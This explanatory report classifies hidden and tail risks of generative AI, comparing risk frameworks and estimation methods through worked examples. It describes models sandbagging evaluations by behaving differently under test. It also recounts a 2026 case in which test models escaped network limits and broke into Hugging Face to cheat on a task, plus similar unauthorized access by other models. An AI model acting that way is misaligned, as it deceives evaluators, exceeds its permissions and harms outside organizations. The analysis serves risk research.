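# Classifying the hidden and tail risks of generative AI

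## What makes a generative AI risk hidden, and what makes it a tail risk?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing material. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known example. The strongest of these systems are also general-purpose AI, meaning that one model can do many kinds of task, from summarizing a contract to writing software, and that other companies can build products on it. Developers test a system for possible harms before release, and researchers collect reports of harm afterwards. These methods work reasonably well for harms that happen often, happen suddenly and have an obvious cause. The terms "hidden risk" and "tail risk" describe different kinds of risk that these methods tend to miss.

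### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm. A model's ability to write malware (software that damages computers or breaks into them) is a hazard even if nobody asks it to write any. Harm is the bad outcome itself. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and defined harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests".

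Spitz and Desbiey, in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, use an older model of risk as a triangle of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, with no risk unless all three are present. Malware does no harm to a hospital whose machines it can't reach, and very little to one whose engineers have already fixed the flaw it relies on. Someone testing a model in a laboratory sees the hazard but usually knows much less about exposure and vulnerability.

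Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The EU AI Act defines it in almost these words (European Commission, *Article 3*). So does the glossary of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations.

Ordinary usage is looser. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) separates four things people mean by "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. In Kasirzadeh's example, a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. When several outcomes are possible, expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by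 its severity. Neither the EU definition nor the glossary requires this calculation. It is one way of combining probability and severity, and it loses some information.

### Two systems with the same expected harm

Suppose system A causes about 1,000 losses a year of $10,000 each. System B causes no loss in most years, but each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected harm is $10 million a year for both A (1,000 × $10,000) and B (0.001 × $10 billion).

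Insurers' standard model for both cases is the compound Poisson process, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The total loss over a period is X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where the number of harmful events, N, and the size of each loss, Z, are random. The average total is the expected number of events multiplied by the average size of a loss. That average alone doesn't show whether the losses are high mainly because there are many events, as in A, or because each loss is large, as in B.

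A and B differ in their distributions, meaning the possible yearly totals and the probability of each. If A's losses are independent of one another, its distribution is a narrow hump, and the total will be within 6 or 7% of $10 million in about 19 years out of 20. B's distribution has nearly all its probability at zero and a very small probability at $10 billion. The tail is the far end of a distribution, where outcomes are improbable and very large. A tail risk is one whose average loss comes from the tail, as all of B's does. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average or, as Perrier (2025) puts it, to dominate aggregate risk.

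Ten years of records for A will contain about 10,000 losses, so an analyst's estimate of the average loss will be close to the true value. The owner of A can treat the losses as a running expense. Knight (1921) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that when a firm knows the probabilities and has enough ventures, its losses become fixed costs.

For B, the chance of ten years without any loss is 0.999¹⁰, or 99%, and an analyst relying on that record would estimate the expected harm at zero. In the other 1% of cases, the record contains at least one loss of $10 billion, so the estimate would be at least $1 billion a year, a hundred or more times too high. No ten-year record therefore gives the right answer, and even a hundred-year record would have about a 90% chance of showing no loss.

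The problem is worse when the analyst doesn't know the odds. Ten years without a disaster are likely if the yearly chance of one is 1 in 1,000, but also if it is 1 in 100 (a 90% chance of a blank record) or 1 in 10,000 (99.9%). The expected harm is $100 million a year at 1 in 100 and $1 million a year at 1 in 10,000, and the records hardly help the analyst choose between them.

### How a risk stays hidden

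A hidden risk is one that does not appear in present tests, records or observations, however likely it is. Unlike "tail", which describes the losses, "hidden" describes what people are in a position to see, so a risk can be hidden from some people and not others. The risk in System B is hidden from anyone who relies on ten years of records, but it would not be hidden from an engineer who had found the fault.

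The simplest reason a risk goes unnoticed is that it is rare. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million prompts, a developer who tries 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of never seeing it. Yet Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them entered one prompt a week, they would get about 700 such answers weekly.

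Other harms build up slowly. Li and colleagues drew their incidents from two public databases that treat an incident as a single event, and one also requires it to be "sudden". If people who rely on chatbots gradually get worse at critical thinking, there is no single event to report. Slow harm can also end in a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh describes how many modest disruptions could weaken institutions until an ordinary shock causes a collapse, and someone watching for one dramatic cause would miss most of this process.

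A third possibility is that many systems fail together. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, points out that a single general-purpose model can underpin many separate applications, some of them in high-stakes settings. A thousand independent copies of system B would cause an average of one $10 billion loss a year, and ten years without a loss would be almost impossible, so the danger would be plain to everyone. If all 1,000 ran on one model and could only fail together, the expected harm would still be $10 billion a year, but the chance of ten years without a loss would return to 99%, and a failure would cause a $10 trillion loss. A milder real-world version would be a programming assistant that puts the same security flaw into software at thousands of companies. No single company's tests would reveal how many others had the same flaw.

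A harm can be hidden from a developer's tests and customer feedback when the victim never used the system. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video has no account with the developer, and the man who made the video has no reason to complain. Most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people or organizations that had not interacted with the AI. In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, the person harmed was usually the user, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. They also conclude that tests of a model's own abilities mostly protect its users. The press evidently still reported these harms, since the incidents reached the databases.

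Finally, a model may behave differently during a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish between the two, and they use the term "sandbagging" for when a model performs below its ability on an evaluation. Suppose a model gives poor answers to test questions about growing dangerous viruses, so its developer releases it without extra safeguards. If the model later gives a customer good answers, the test result was worse than no result, because the developer relied on it. More questions of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, though they would have helped if the good answers were merely rare.

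Several of these examples are not improbable. The clearest case may be concealed use, such as a student handing in a chatbot's essay or an employee using one to write reports against company policy. Li and colleagues suspect that this is common but seldom reported, because the people doing it hide it. They have no figure for how common it is, but their collection contains 80 cases of undisclosed or unwelcome use, presumably the ones that somebody noticed.

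The reverse also occurs. The possibility that a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon is a tail risk, and there is nothing hidden about the idea. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule it out. The two properties therefore give four combinations:

| | In plain view | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | False AI-generated material in court filings | Concealed use of chatbots at school or work |
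| **Rare and very severe** | Help for a novice making a biological weapon | An undiscovered flaw in one model beneath thousands of products |

Regulators need different remedies for the two properties. Better reporting would reveal concealed use within months, but it would do very little about undiscovered flaws, which have produced nothing to report.

### Risk, uncertainty and black swans

Unlike System B, real systems don't come with known odds. Economists call this "uncertainty", following Knight, who kept "risk" for cases where the probabilities can be measured, by calculation or from statistics of past cases. He thought they usually can't be measured because the situation is "in a high degree unique", so there is no group of similar cases to count. Fire insurance is possible because houses resemble one another, but a new frontier model has no large group of similar earlier releases to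 compare it with.

Knight thought that people facing a unique case still make decisions, by turning their opinion into rough odds and acting on them much as they would on a real probability. He also thought that sensible people rarely treat one gamble in isolation, because later gambles will balance it, but he made an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life. That exception applies to the owner of system B if a $10 billion loss would bankrupt them. Later years without a loss could not make up for it, so an expected harm of $10 million a year describes the owner's risk poorly.

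Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI goes beyond Knight's problem of unknown probabilities. When regulators assess a new drug, they may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what harm it does. With the most advanced AI, they write, the relevant events cannot all be listed, and no one can assign a probability to an event that has not been identified. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who infer future dangers only from past ones can consider only the first group.

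To reduce the number of unimagined events, Carpenter and colleagues want teams to repeatedly write detailed AI scenarios and underwriters to price them. Their model is a 2024 exercise in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The insurers had to produce figures even though no such attack had occurred. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this approach cannot remove the underlying ambiguity. It adds to the list of imagined events, but no one can say what share of all possible events that list covers.

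*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) contains the more basic objection that it makes little sense to call a harm a "risk" if it is unknown, perhaps even inconceivable, and its probability cannot be quantified, because the word implies a probability and some control over the future. This is a fair complaint about any table that gives such a harm a precise score. It is less persuasive as a reason to drop the word, since in most of the cases that worry regulators, people can describe the event and defend a range of probabilities, though not a single number. Below, "risk" covers those cases too, and "uncertainty" means that no probability is defensible.

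A black swan is a narrower idea than a hidden risk or a tail risk. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about chance, gave the phrase its current sense. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, gives such an event three attributes. It lies outside normal expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility", it has an extreme impact, and people afterward invent explanations that make it look predictable. System B is not a black swan to anyone who knows the odds. Taleb adds that surprise can be part of the cause. In his example, if people had thought the attacks of September 11, 2001 conceivable the day before, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would have failed.

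Kolt uses "algorithmic black swans" to mean large-scale harms to society from the wide adoption of unsafe AI, including damage to political institutions and critical infrastructure. A harm that a scholar can describe in advance does not easily meet Taleb's first condition for a black swan. Kolt grants that nobody can reliably forecast unknown unknowns, but replies that public health officials and financial regulators prepare for surprises anyway. That is a good argument for preparing, but calling these harms black swans stretches the term. The rest of this report uses "black swan" in Taleb's sense and classifies the dangers Kolt names as tail risks or, where they are gradual, as hidden risks.

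### Three groups, and two meanings of "systemic risk"

Kolt also identifies three gaps in regulation that suggest a convenient way to divide the subject. High-stakes failures are unintended malfunctions with severe consequences, such as a fault in a model that helps run a water supply. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as in fraud and cyberattacks, which can spread quickly once the tools are widely available. Systemic effects are society-wide changes that come from many people using AI, such as a slow shift in what people know or value. These working categories are not an official standard, but they are close to the International AI Safety Report's categories of malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks.

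The last of those labels, "systemic risk", causes confusion because European law defines it differently. For Bengio and colleagues, systemic risks arise from the way AI changes behavior, organizations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

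The Act's definition of systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities, while the one used by Bengio and colleagues does not. A frontier model that helps someone make a biological weapon poses a systemic risk under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues classify the same danger as malicious use. They would count a gradual loss of critical thinking among people who use ordinary chatbots as a systemic risk, but it may well fall outside the Act's definition because it is hard to argue that the harm is specific to the most advanced models. From here on, "systemic risk (EU)" means the legal category, which includes misuse and loss of control, and "systemic effect" means the society-wide change.

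## How do existing frameworks sort these risks, and do the categories hold?

Both meanings of "systemic risk" are reasonable because they serve different purposes. Bengio and colleagues sort dangers by how the harm comes about, while the AI Act's definition identifies the models whose developers have extra duties. Many disagreements between AI risk frameworks come from similar differences in purpose.

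Many frameworks classify AI risks, but they use terms inconsistently. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 documents that classify these risks, all but five of them published after 2020, and extracted 1,725 entries. They found authors using the same word for different dangers, as well as several words for the same one. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

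To compare the frameworks, suppose 400 hospitals use the same AI assistant and together ask it 10 million questions about drug doses a year. For one unusual combination of kidney disease and medication, the assistant always recommends ten times the right dose. The combination comes up once in 100,000 questions, so the assistant gives about 100 wrong answers a year, or one per hospital every four years. Some doctors notice and some patients are harmed, and each hospital sees so few errors that it treats its own as a one-off. The risk is hidden, but it isn't a tail risk, because the yearly total across all the hospitals stays close to 100.

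### Sorting by how the harm comes about

Bengio and colleagues use three broad categories. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output and AI systems acting outside anyone's control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

The wrong dose is a malfunction, specifically a reliability problem. That label usefully directs investigators to the assistant's design and testing rather than to a search for a culprit. But it applies equally well to a chatbot that gives one customer the wrong opening hours, and it carries no information about the 400 hospitals. There may also be a systemic effect. If doctors stopped checking doses because the assistant was nearly always right, their growing dependence on it would have contributed to the harm to patients.

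Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed an earlier split in 2019 between accidents, misuse and structural risks. They worried that people who think only of accidents and misuse focus on the faulty machine or malicious user at the last step before the harm. Structural risks come from the incentives, competition and institutions that AI changes and that in turn influence how companies build and use it.

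In the hospital case, the wrong answer is the accident. The structural causes are whatever led 400 hospitals to buy the same product and left a doctor on a night shift with no time to check a dose. Pressure to cut costs might explain both, and no test of the model would reveal it. Nearly every accident has causes of this kind, so the structural category almost inevitably overlaps with the others, which is its weakness. It is also harder to assign responsibility for addressing cost pressure than for correcting a dosing error.

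### Sorting by cause and by area of harm

Slattery and colleagues tried to merge the frameworks they had collected into a single scheme but could not, because some dealt with causes and others with kinds of harm. They instead built two taxonomies and sorted the entries under both.

The Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused it), intent (whether the outcome was expected or unexpected in the pursuit of a goal), and timing (whether it occurred before or after deployment). Each of the three also has an "Other" option. The Domain Taxonomy groups risks into seven areas, such as misinformation or malicious actors, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

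Most people would call the wrong dose unintentional and place it after deployment. The entity is harder to classify because the assistant gave the wrong answer, but a developer may have trained it on faulty data, and a doctor accepted the result. "Other" covers harms that arise from the interaction of people and AI, and it may well be the best choice. The domain is no easier to choose, since the case fits three subdomains, which are lack of capability or robustness, false or misleading information, and overreliance, whose description mentions medical emergencies.

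All three labels could help a safety team, which might test the model on unusual patients, require the assistant to show where a dose comes from, and find out how often doctors check it. But the team would not learn how much any of this matters. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository lacks information on likelihood, severity and the interactions between risks, so the wrong dose would get the same entry whether one hospital or many used the assistant. A later Delphi study built on the same taxonomy was an attempt to narrow this gap.

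The repository's percentages are shares of entries in documents, so a danger that 30 frameworks mention can appear 30 times, whether or not it has ever hurt anyone. AI systems are the cause in 42% of the classified entries and humans in 38%. Intentional and unintentional causes account for 35% each. Only 13% of the entries concern the period before deployment, against 62% for the period after it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human share with training requirements and the AI share with technical standards, but this relies too heavily on the percentages. On timing, they say that the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which they did not collect.

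### Sorting by shape over time, and by several features at once

Kasirzadeh divides existential risks, in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its ability to thrive, into decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk comes from one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many modest disruptions that could slowly lead to collapse.

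A dosing error fits neither description, but the contrast is also useful for smaller harms. In Kasirzadeh's account, an accumulative risk begins with a disturbance that spreads across connected systems. Feedback amplifies it until the whole system reaches a threshold and changes abruptly. The hospital errors add up without compounding, because a wrong dose in Leeds does not make one in Lyon more likely. They would belong to an accumulative process only if, say, news of the errors led patients to distrust doctors and therefore skip vaccinations, and the resulting outbreaks overloaded the hospitals.

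Accumulative risks are hard to recognize in time, especially when partial recoveries interrupt the decline. Kasirzadeh suggests inputs for setting a critical threshold, including expert judgment and continuous monitoring, but leaves the actual values to other work.

A different approach is to describe each risk by several features and not force it into one box. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven:

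- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the outcome.
- **Competency:** whether the model succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted.
- **Entity:** whether the source is a human, an AI or a combination.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent is responsible or several interact.
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows a direct chain or involves feedback and cascades.
- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
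- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

Chin applies them to six catastrophic risks, among them cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction and two kinds of loss of control. In four of the six, the model is "competent", so the danger comes from what it can do. The wrong dose comes from incompetence, so leading developers would not be looking for it when they test for dangerous abilities. Its other features are mostly easy to classify: the error is unintentional, involves one agent, and has a first-order effect through a direct chain. None of the seven features covers how many hospitals depend on the same model.

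The simplest frameworks are lists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists twelve risks in its July 2024 profile for generative AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias and homogenization; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration. "Confabulation" is NIST's word for confidently worded false output, often called hallucination.

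The hospital case fits at least three entries on this list. The dose is a confabulation, the doctor's trust in it falls under human-AI configuration, and the hospitals' dependence on an outside supplier falls under the value chain. A compliance officer can work through such a list in an afternoon, but its entries are of different types. Confabulation is something a model does, privacy is something a person can lose, and the value chain is a source of problems, so one event can easily appear three times.

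| Framework | Where the wrong dose goes | What the label adds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction (reliability) | Nobody meant harm, so look at design and testing | The number of hospitals affected |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident with structural causes | Cost pressure and dependence on one product | A clear person to act |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unintentional, after deployment; three possible subdomains | Several lines of inquiry | Likelihood and severity |
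| Kasirzadeh | Neither category | Whether errors merely add up or compound | Any place for harms below the existential level, taken singly |
| Chin | Unintentional, incompetent, direct | Tests for dangerous abilities would miss it | Likelihood, severity and shared dependence |
| NIST | Confabulation and two other entries | A quick checklist | A single way of dividing the subject |

No column of this table corresponds to "hidden" or "tail". Kasirzadeh's accumulative category comes closest, since slow harms often go unnoticed, but the wrong dose is hidden because nobody combines the hospitals' records, rather than because the harm is slow. Klinke and Renn, whose risk classes appear in a later section, do sort by likelihood, severity and uncertainty.

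### Overlaps and gaps

AI risk frameworks seldom meet the textbook standard for classification, which requires categories to be both exclusive (each risk belongs in only one) and complete (every risk belongs in at least one).

Slattery and colleagues say that their seven domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, is relevant to both the misinformation and malicious actors domains. They put each entry in the single subdomain that seemed most relevant. The categories in the Causal Taxonomy don't overlap, but only because anything unclear or mixed goes into "Other", which holds 21% of the entries for entity, about 30% for intent and 25% for timing.

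Overlap between categories causes problems when people use categories meant for searching to produce statistics. A regulator who wants to know what share of incidents are misuse needs each incident to count once. A hospital safety officer looking for incidents benefits from overlap, because a wrong dose with three labels will turn up in searches for any of the three.

Gaps are a bigger problem for anyone worried about hidden risks. The average framework in the repository covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. A company that used a typical framework as its checklist would miss two-thirds of the subdomains. Some frameworks are narrow on purpose. Bengio and colleagues included bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright in their 2025 edition but left them out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

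The Domain Taxonomy's history shows how quickly a good framework can become incomplete. Slattery and colleagues started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and others, one of the most cited and comprehensive they found. They tried to sort the collected entries into it and created new categories for those that didn't fit. Most commonly, these entries concerned failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems themselves, and competition between developers. AI safety failures became a new domain, which now includes models that pursue goals their developers did not want.

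This method guarantees that the finished taxonomy fits the literature, but the literature may not match the risks that exist. The search covered only documents in English and excluded taxonomies for a single sector, such as medicine. Only 7% of the frameworks included harms from interactions between AI agents, although companies now run agents in large teams. Collecting existing frameworks also can't reveal events that, in Carpenter and colleagues' terms, nobody has imagined.

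### Would two people choose the same category?

A category is of little use for counting if the result depends on who does the sorting. To check this, researchers have two people, called coders, label the same items independently and then compare the labels. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two coders who both favor one label will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents. Both choose "malfunction" for 70 and "misuse" for 10, and they disagree about the other 20, with ten going each way. They agree on 80%. But each coder has used "malfunction" 80 times and "misuse" 20 times. If they had handed out the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

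κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each coder had used the two labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Slattery and colleagues report no such figure for their taxonomies. One of three authors coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and they say they have not tested whether outsiders can sort new risks reliably. The paper's 91% agreement rate comes from an earlier step, in which two authors agreed on the relevance of 21 out of 23 articles. How much agreement beyond chance that represents depends on how many articles each author accepted. Kappa would be about 0.83 if each had accepted about half of them, but slightly below zero if each had accepted only one, and not the same one.

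Chin's paper gives the codes for each risk twice, in the discussion and in a summary table. For gradual loss of control, competency and order are both "variable" in the discussion, but "competent" and "first-order" in the table. The other 40 codes match, so this is probably a slip.

Some of the matching codes are more doubtful. Chin codes the reach of weapons of mass destruction as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved in the activity. But almost all victims of an engineered pandemic would have no connection to the model or the attacker, so another coder could reasonably choose "externalized". Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective and that other dimensions might be useful.

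In the paper by Slattery and colleagues, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses the two numbers. An analyst who merged data from both sources by number would mix fraud with cyberattacks and weapons.

### When a distinction changes the remedy

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Singapore's government technology agency, recommends dividing a risk category further only when the finer distinction supports a different way of reducing the risk. Its taxonomy separates medical, legal and financial advice so that the agency can run only the tests that suit each chatbot. For example, a chatbot for teaching biology should be free to discuss medical topics, so it can skip the medical test. The taxonomy also divides hateful content by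 severity, because a user might get a warning for discriminatory language but a ban for hate speech.

Under the rule, it hardly matters whether someone files the hospital's wrong dose under "false information" or "lack of robustness", because the developer has to correct the same fault. It is much more important to know whether the error is confined to one hospital or comes from a flaw that 400 share. A single hospital can add a second check, but a shared flaw calls for pooled error reports and a warning to every customer on the same day. Of the frameworks above, only NIST's value-chain entry and the structural category even indirectly reflect this difference.

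Chin connects categories to remedies. For intentional harm, the measures include checking who customers are, disrupting malicious users and securing models. For unintentional harm, they include clearer accountability and studying the causes of failures. The distinction by intent therefore easily passes Goh and colleagues' test. Other distinctions are less useful for choosing remedies. "Capability evaluations" appear both for competent models and for human-caused risks, and Chin lists no specific measures for first-order or internalized harms.

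The rule has a drawback for tail risks. Goh and colleagues also advise organizations to concentrate on concrete, present-day harms, because existential risk offers them little practical guidance. This is sensible for an agency about to release a chatbot, but it would be a poor rule for a national regulator to apply strictly, because a danger with no known remedy would lose its category and probably its research budget. A better version might keep any distinction that changes either the remedy or what people should watch for.

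A category can also point to the right remedy without giving an auditor anything to check. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, complain that almost all existing taxonomies only list risks. They consider naming a risk the easy part. An auditor must then test a real system for it, express the result as a number, and use that number to reach a judgment that will stand up to challenge.

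Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate the steps with leaks of personal information. They measure how often a model reveals an email address that someone has put into its context. In published results, GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, revealed none of the addresses when simply asked, 51% when the prompt included one example of a leak, and 84% when it included three. They convert these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale up to 5 and grade the model by its worst result, which gives it an E. An average would have hidden the sharp increase in leaks after one example.

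The criticism is fair, although it comes from a company that sells audits and keeps most of its own thresholds private. The example is also an easy one, because the failure is so frequent under pressure. The wrong dose has a rate of 0.001%, so a scale that converts rates into severity would place it near the bottom, next to trivial faults. Galdon Clavell and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that a single leak in a regulated setting may deserve a higher severity whatever the rate. But an auditor must first find the error. Goh and colleagues tested two chatbots with 35,200 prompts. That many randomly chosen dosing questions would have only about a 30% chance of including the fatal combination at least once.

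### The break-in at Hugging Face

A cyberattack in July 2026 was less clear-cut than the hospital case, whose author knows everything about it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder in part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the entire intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

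Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intrusion had been carried out by its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. To measure how well the models could attack computer systems, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse requests to do so and left off the filters it uses in its products. The models were not supposed to have direct access to the internet, but they found a way onto it, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

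METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated independently. The CyberWire reports that METR found the agents had received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat once they realized this. No one appears to have wanted the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, and according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the developers had not anticipated the escape.

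Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks under malicious use, but this attack resulted from a malfunction, most likely a loss of control. It is harder to classify as a high-stakes failure because the known damage was limited. In the Domain Taxonomy, it fits both cyberattacks, under the malicious-actors domain, and "AI pursuing its own goals", whose description mentions reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the designers did not want). It could also fit "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which includes cyber offense.

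The attack is hard to classify by intent or timing under the Causal Taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, without specifying whose goal. OpenAI did not expect the break-in, so for OpenAI it was unintentional. But the models were pursuing a goal and expected to reach it by getting into Hugging Face's systems, so if the entity is "AI", the intent should arguably be "intentional". As for timing, the prototype had not reached any customer, which would put the attack among the 13% of risks classified as occurring before deployment. However, OpenAI describes only the prototype as "pre-release", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already out.

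Chin notes that AIs could in theory carry out cyberattacks without human involvement, yet codes cyber offense as intentional. The remedies for intentional harm would not have helped much in July. Checking customers' identities, for example, is pointless when the only user is the developer's own test team. OpenAI responded mostly with containment. It tightened controls on its infrastructure, which slowed research somewhat, and planned stronger monitoring of internal tests. But "cyberattack" was a useful category for Hugging Face, whose security staff had to detect the intruder and shut it out, and did so before they knew whether any human had intended the intrusion.

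The case crosses categories mainly because "cyberattack" describes the harm and "malfunction" describes the mechanism. Recording both would remove most of the confusion. The problem of intent would remain, and it has legal consequences. Sokhansanj's *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may have to act. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers over whether to rely on the existing US hacking statute, consumer-protection regulation or a new federal law. The question was still open in November, when scholars met at Harvard Law School to discuss how government should respond (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026).

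Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that the real lesson is not that AI went rogue, and that self-serving hype pushes regulators toward the wrong fixes. The facts give this view some support, since people at OpenAI chose to weaken the safeguards, designed the barrier that failed and ran the test. A regulator who files the case under "AI" may concentrate on the models' behavior and neglect the rules for testing them. One who files it under "human" may neglect the models' behavior, even though nobody instructed them to attack another company. "Other", for harm that arises between people and AI, is the most accurate label but gives a regulator the least direction.

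The right category for a risk may also change with time. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case over the July attack would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show that the company or someone in it was at least reckless. But Calo adds that it should now be easier to prove that such an event was foreseeable. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during similar tests, so the next developer whose models break out of a test will find it much harder to call the outcome unexpected.

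## How likely are rare, severe failures, and can they be measured before release?

The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, and developers rely mainly on tests to predict what a model will do after release. Nobody has a defensible estimate of how likely most severe failures are. Researchers can make a narrower measurement of how often a model produces a particular kind of bad output, and since 2024 they have developed ways to estimate rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people will use the model, and they may be badly wrong if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test.

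### What a clean test shows

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. If a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all n prompts in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and it is smaller at any higher failure rate. So if a model has no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

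Finding no failures in 35,200 prompts, as many as Goh and colleagues used, would put the failure rate below about 1 in 12,000. That would not rule out the hospital assistant's dosing error, which occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the supplier would need correct answers to 300,000 randomly chosen dosing questions. Because 3/n is only an upper limit, the true rate could still be far lower.

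Heavy use after release makes even rare failures likely. If a model fails on average once in a million queries, the expected number of failures in a million queries is one, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. The chance is below 100% because some batches of a million queries contain several failures while others contain none. After three million queries, it rises to 95%.

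Together, the two calculations imply that the test would have to be three times as large as the deployment. A developer who wants 95% confidence that N queries will cause no more than one failure on average needs 3N trials without a failure.

The rule is also valid only if the test prompts are a random sample of real use and somebody recognizes every failure. Developers often choose difficult or hostile prompts instead, which are useful for finding out whether a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

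### Forecasting from near misses

Wu and Hilton began this line of work in 2024 by asking how to estimate the chance that a small language model will produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word) when that chance is too low to measure by random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reports that Wu and Hilton's searches for prompts that trigger the token often find none, so the estimate is zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods, which uses the model's internal calculations, avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

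Parulekar and Liu's method often did better when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help with weapons would probably prefer that tendency, since an overestimate mostly wastes auditors' time.

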